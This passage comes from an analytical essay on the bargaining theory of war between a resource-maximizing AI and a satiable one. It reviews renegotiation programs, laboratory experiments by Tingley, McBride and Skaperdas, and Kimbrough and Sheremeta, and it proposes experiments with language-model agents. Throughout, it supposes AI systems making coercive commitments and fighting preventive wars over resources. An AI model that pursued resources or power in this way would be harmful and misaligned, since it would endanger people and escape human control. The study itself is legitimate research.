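Waiting to see what the other side does can also backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* points out that Alice could tell her program to demand more if Bob looks at it before choosing his own, since looking would suggest that he intends to adapt to her demands. Bob may therefore choose without looking, even though this makes a clash more likely. He might also make himself unable to learn of her commitments, to show her that she can't influence him by committing first.

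DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. It shows that conflict is possible even when there is no danger that M will break its promise. In an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he worries that the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

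He and his colleagues have also looked for ways to make a clash less harmful. One is to have both AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but honor the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) formally defines another, the *renegotiation program*, which has a default way of bargaining. If two such programs' defaults would lead to a bad outcome, and both programs allow a switch to the same better one, they make that switch.

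*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that a more elaborate version of the renegotiation program guarantees each side at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. An efficient deal is one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Each AI has reason to adopt the program if both commit at the same time, their commitments are fully credible, and neither expects the other to bargain harder because of the offer to renegotiate.

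The guarantee would do much more for M than for S. The worst efficient deal for M gives it 0.8, since any smaller share would leave S with resources it couldn't use, while the worst efficient deal for S gives it nothing. If their demands clashed, M would therefore be sure of at least 0.8, twice what it could expect from a war, but S would be sure only of doing no worse than in a war.

S may gain more by binding itself than by binding M. Under gradual concession, S could not credibly threaten to fight over a small slice. If it could irrevocably commit itself to fight for its 0.2, and M learned of this before making its own commitment, M would do better to stop at 0.8. When war destroys a fifth of all resources, this is true however strong M becomes. When war destroys 2%, it is true until M's chance of winning reaches about 82%. Above that, M would rather fight, and S would have committed itself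 to a war it would probably lose. S would also have to measure its share correctly, because it could not back down from a war triggered by a measurement error.

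## What experiments show on the points where the views part

The views above make different predictions about M and S mainly because they start from different assumptions, and calculation can't show which assumptions fit real behavior. Laboratory experiments can test some of them. They can show whether people fight just because power is about to shift, whether payments keep the peace when nobody enforces the bargain, and whether a longer future together makes fighting more or less likely.

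### Fighting before the odds get worse

Governments seldom go to war for a single reason, so it is hard to tell from history whether they fought because they feared decline or because they misjudged the enemy. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the two causes in the laboratory. A commitment problem sharply increased how often players fought, but private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. Quek also found that Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War fit the experimental results.

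These findings suggest that M's growth could lead to war even if M and S knew everything about each other. They are weaker evidence that information doesn't matter, because players who already have a strong reason to fight may not react much to another one.

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley gave every pair of players the same shift in power and varied the chance that their game would continue. In each period, player A proposed how to divide a prize worth $1. If player B refused, both lost 20 cents and the computer drew a winner, who received that prize and all later ones. A had a 30% chance of winning the draw in the first period and 70% after that. The chance of another period was always 0.3 for 36 students and 0.7 for another 36.

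With a 0.7 chance of continuing, B should refuse any first offer. Fighting at once is worth $2.13 to B on average. Accepting is worth only $1.56, even if A gives B the whole first prize, because A will offer B little once A is stronger. With a 0.3 chance of continuing, the later periods matter much less, so B should accept 73 cents or more.

The students played two full sets of matches against different partners. In the first set, B refused the first offer 55% of the time with the short future and 54% with the long one. In the second set, the rates were 51% and 63%. That difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference for generous offers was much clearer. When A offered at least 70 cents, experienced players refused 35% of the time if the future was short and 61% if it was long. Resentment of a mean offer can't easily explain these refusals, so B seems to have refused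 because of what would happen later.

People were still far from the theory's prediction that everyone in the long-future group would fight and nobody in the short-future group would. Some of the fighting in the short-future group happened because A offered too little, an average of 63 cents even in the second set. But more than a third of the players with a long future accepted an offer when they could have expected more from a fight.

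Players moved closer to the theory as they gained experience. In a separate group, students who had just heard a lecture on repeated games refused about 9 percentage points more often than those who had not, although the difference could be due to chance. If better strategists fight more in this situation, AI systems might be more likely than students to start a preventive war.

### When a longer future makes war more attractive

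Expecting to meet again often helps people cooperate. The economist Pedro Dal Bó found this in experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who betrays a partner today can expect betrayal in return. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) kept Dal Bó's chances that the game would continue but used a game in which the loser of a fight can never retaliate.

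Seventy-two students at the University of California, Los Angeles, took part in the experiment. In each round, two players competed for 100 points, and each spent 30 points on arms. If both chose to split the prize, each made a profit of 20. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 of the 100 points, and each had an even chance of winning. The winner made a profit of 40 in that round and 100 in every later round, because it no longer needed arms. The loser lost 30 in that round and got nothing in later rounds.

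The two players were equally strong, and neither expected to decline. The only reason to fight was to avoid paying for future arms, the motive that worried Eisenhower in 1953. For players who care only about average earnings, fighting is more profitable if the chance of another round is above one-third.

| Chance of another round | Average points for each player if both split | Average points for each player if they fight | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
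|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The effect of a longer future was much larger than in Tingley's experiment, perhaps because the choice was simpler. Players had only two options, and neither could change its mind once both had chosen to split. In the first row, only about a quarter of players chose to fight when fighting was a bad bet, but because peace required both players to choose it, this was enough to cause a fight in half the pairs.

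McBride and Skaperdas did not test satiable players, but their numbers show how one would change the game. Suppose that S wants no more than a profit of 20 points per round and that it treats any loss as no worse than getting nothing. If S and M could divide the prize unequally, they would have 40 points per round to share after paying for arms:

- With a 0.5 chance of another round, M can expect 27.5 points per round from fighting. S needs 10 points per round to be as well off as it would be in a fight. They need 37.5 in total, so they can settle. Two maximizers would need 55.
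- With a 0.75 chance, M needs 38.75 and S still needs 10. The total is 48.75, so they fight.

A limited appetite would therefore make peace possible in the middle row of the table but not in the last. The equal split would fully satisfy S however long the future is. M would start the fight, whereas in the earlier power-shift example S attacked first because it feared M's growth.

A longer future helps S if S would survive a war, because M then has more future payments to lose by attacking. If S would not survive, a longer future makes victory worth more to M.

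### Payments that nobody enforces

The simplest theory predicts that nobody will offer a payment if the deal can't be enforced. *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) tested this with 104 students in the United States. Two players competed for a prize of 60. As in Beviá and Corchón's model, each player's chance of winning a fight was their share of the total spending, and both lost what they spent.

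One group of students could only fight. In a second group, one player could offer the other a payment, and a player who accepted it had to give up any claim to the prize. In a third group, a player could accept the payment and fight anyway. The computer paired the students with new, anonymous partners in each of 30 periods, so nobody could build a reputation.

Pairs avoided a fight 68% of the time when acceptance was binding and 14% of the time when it was not. Without enforcement, they were more likely to avoid a fight when the payment offered was larger. They did so after 9% of offers below 20, 33% of offers between 20 and 40, and 46% of larger offers.

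This success rate is too low for a payer who wants money. Fighting without paying was worth about 6 on average, while a player who offered 30 with a one-third chance of peace could expect to lose about 6. But S loses nothing by paying out of its surplus, so if a large payment raises the chance of peace from 9% to 46%, S should make it, as long as M can't use the payment to win the next war. In the experiment, a payment did not improve the receiver's odds unless the receiver chose to spend more on fighting.

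Unenforced offers also reduced average spending in the fights that followed, from 29.3 per player when no payments were possible to 24. The lower spending accounted for 61% of the gain in players' combined earnings, and avoided fights accounted for the other 39%.

Binding offers failed about a third of the time, even though the average rejected offer was 23.3, far more than a fight was worth. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning and that others dislike unequal deals. A satiable human might refuse a good settlement for the same reasons. An AI might not share these motives, so the rate of conflict among students may be a poor guide to the rate among AIs.

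In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's (2014) *Why can't we be friends?*, a follow-up using the unenforced version of the game, some students earned the right to make the offer by doing well on a quiz. These pairs were 44% more likely to avoid a fight than pairs whose roles the computer assigned at random, partly because players who had earned their position made larger offers. But those players also spent more on the fight if the other player took the money and fought anyway, which offset the benefit of having fewer fights. Such anger could help S, because M would have more reason to keep the peace after being paid if it expected S to retaliate whatever the losses.

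The students in both experiments had no further dealings with each other. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) instead kept 198 students in the same pairs for 30 periods. Each period, a pair could flip a coin for an indivisible prize of 100, but the loser could reject the result and fight. Powell raised this problem with settling disputes by lottery. The students knew when the game would end, so by Shavell and Spier's backward reasoning, the loser should have fought in every period.

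Most losers accepted the result anyway. When every pair saw the coin toss for free, 54% avoided a fight, compared with 41% when both players had to choose to see it. When seeing it cost each player 5, only 20% avoided a fight, because most pairs never tossed the coin. But both players honored the result in 76% of the pairs that paid, compared with 58% of those that chose a free toss. Willingness to pay may have identified the cooperative players, or it may have made each player more inclined to return the other's goodwill. These rates exclude the first four periods and the last one, when players were still settling down or reacting to the end of the game.

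Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a peace that S keeps by making transfers in instalments, since each player repeatedly gives something up and expects the other to do the same. But losing one toss did not weaken a student at the next, so the experiment supports repeated transfers from a surplus with little military value, and is much weaker evidence about a transfer of four-fifths of everything.

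### Why satiable players are missing

Researchers usually pay their subjects in money. Average earnings in these experiments were typically between $17 and $34, and no ordinary student would stop wanting money after earning that much. Nearly every test of the bargaining theory of war has therefore used two players who both want more, even though Schultz and Goemans's maps suggest that limited aims are common among states.

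No published experiment appears to have tested how language-model agents bargain over resources as their relative power changes, or to have compared agents with limited goals to agents with unlimited ones. Forethought has early results on models trained to avoid risk, but these concern choices between gambles, and a model that chooses cautiously on its own might still bargain badly against a rival.

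Experimenters can create a satiable player by capping what they pay it, so they don't need to find people who are tired of money. Suppose that two players divide 100 tokens in each round, and that there is always a 95% chance of another round. M earns 1 cent per token. S earns 5 cents per token for the first 20 and nothing for any more. Both can therefore earn up to $1 per round, but S has no financial reason to want more than 20 tokens. In a comparison group, a second maximizer with the same pay rate as M takes S's place. If the players fight, the winner gets 80 tokens in that round and every later one, and the other 20 are lost.

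The table gives one treatment for each view. The predictions assume players who calculate correctly and care only about their average earnings.

| View | Treatment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A limited appetite makes peace cheap | The odds stay even, and M demands 80 tokens every round | S accepts. A maximizer in its place fights. |
| Shifting power breaks the settlement | M's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first round | If M makes the demands, S and a maximizer in its place both fight at once. If they make the demands instead, S keeps the peace and the maximizer still fights. |
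| Each concession pays for the next demand | Both start with 50 tokens, M's chance of winning equals its share, and M makes every demand | Nobody fights, but S has only about 3 tokens left after 20 demands. A maximizer in its place has about 39. |
| Peace can be bought in instalments | The odds stay even, S holds all the tokens, and S can pay M either once or after every peaceful round | M attacks after a single payment. If S pays 40 tokens after every round, the peace holds. |
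| S must first learn what its rival wants | The rival asks for 10 more tokens at a time, and each concession weakens S. The rival may be content with 60, 70 or 80 tokens, or may want everything | S concedes up to 80 tokens while it is unsure. If it knows from the start that its rival is a maximizer, it fights at once. |
| AI systems could bind themselves | M's chance will rise to 0.9 and M makes the demands, but M can first set a permanent limit on its own share | M sets a limit just below 90 tokens, and S keeps the peace. |

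The comparison in the second row is especially useful because it could show whether S's appetite matters more than its bargaining position. If S fought even when it made the demands, its limited appetite would protect it much less than the theory implies. If S kept the peace even when M made the demands, fear of future decline would be a weaker cause of war than Powell's condition suggests.

The third row predicts that S will lose almost everything without a fight. So besides counting fights, the researchers would have to record how many tokens S held in each round and whether it could have done better by resisting earlier.

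The experimenters should first check that the payment rule makes people satiable. They could offer each S player a choice between 15 tokens for certain and an even chance of 80 or nothing. The 15 tokens are worth 75 cents, and the gamble is worth 50 cents on average. A player who chose the gamble would probably have misunderstood the rule or enjoyed winning for its own sake, as some of Kimbrough and Sheremeta's students may have done.

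To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of fighting from 60% to 40%, the test would need about 95 independent pairs of people in each group. Language-model agents could play that many matches much more cheaply, but a model instructed to aim for 20 tokens might only be imitating a satiable agent. A better test would train some models to pursue a limited amount and others to pursue as much as possible, then have them bargain in situations absent from both groups' training.
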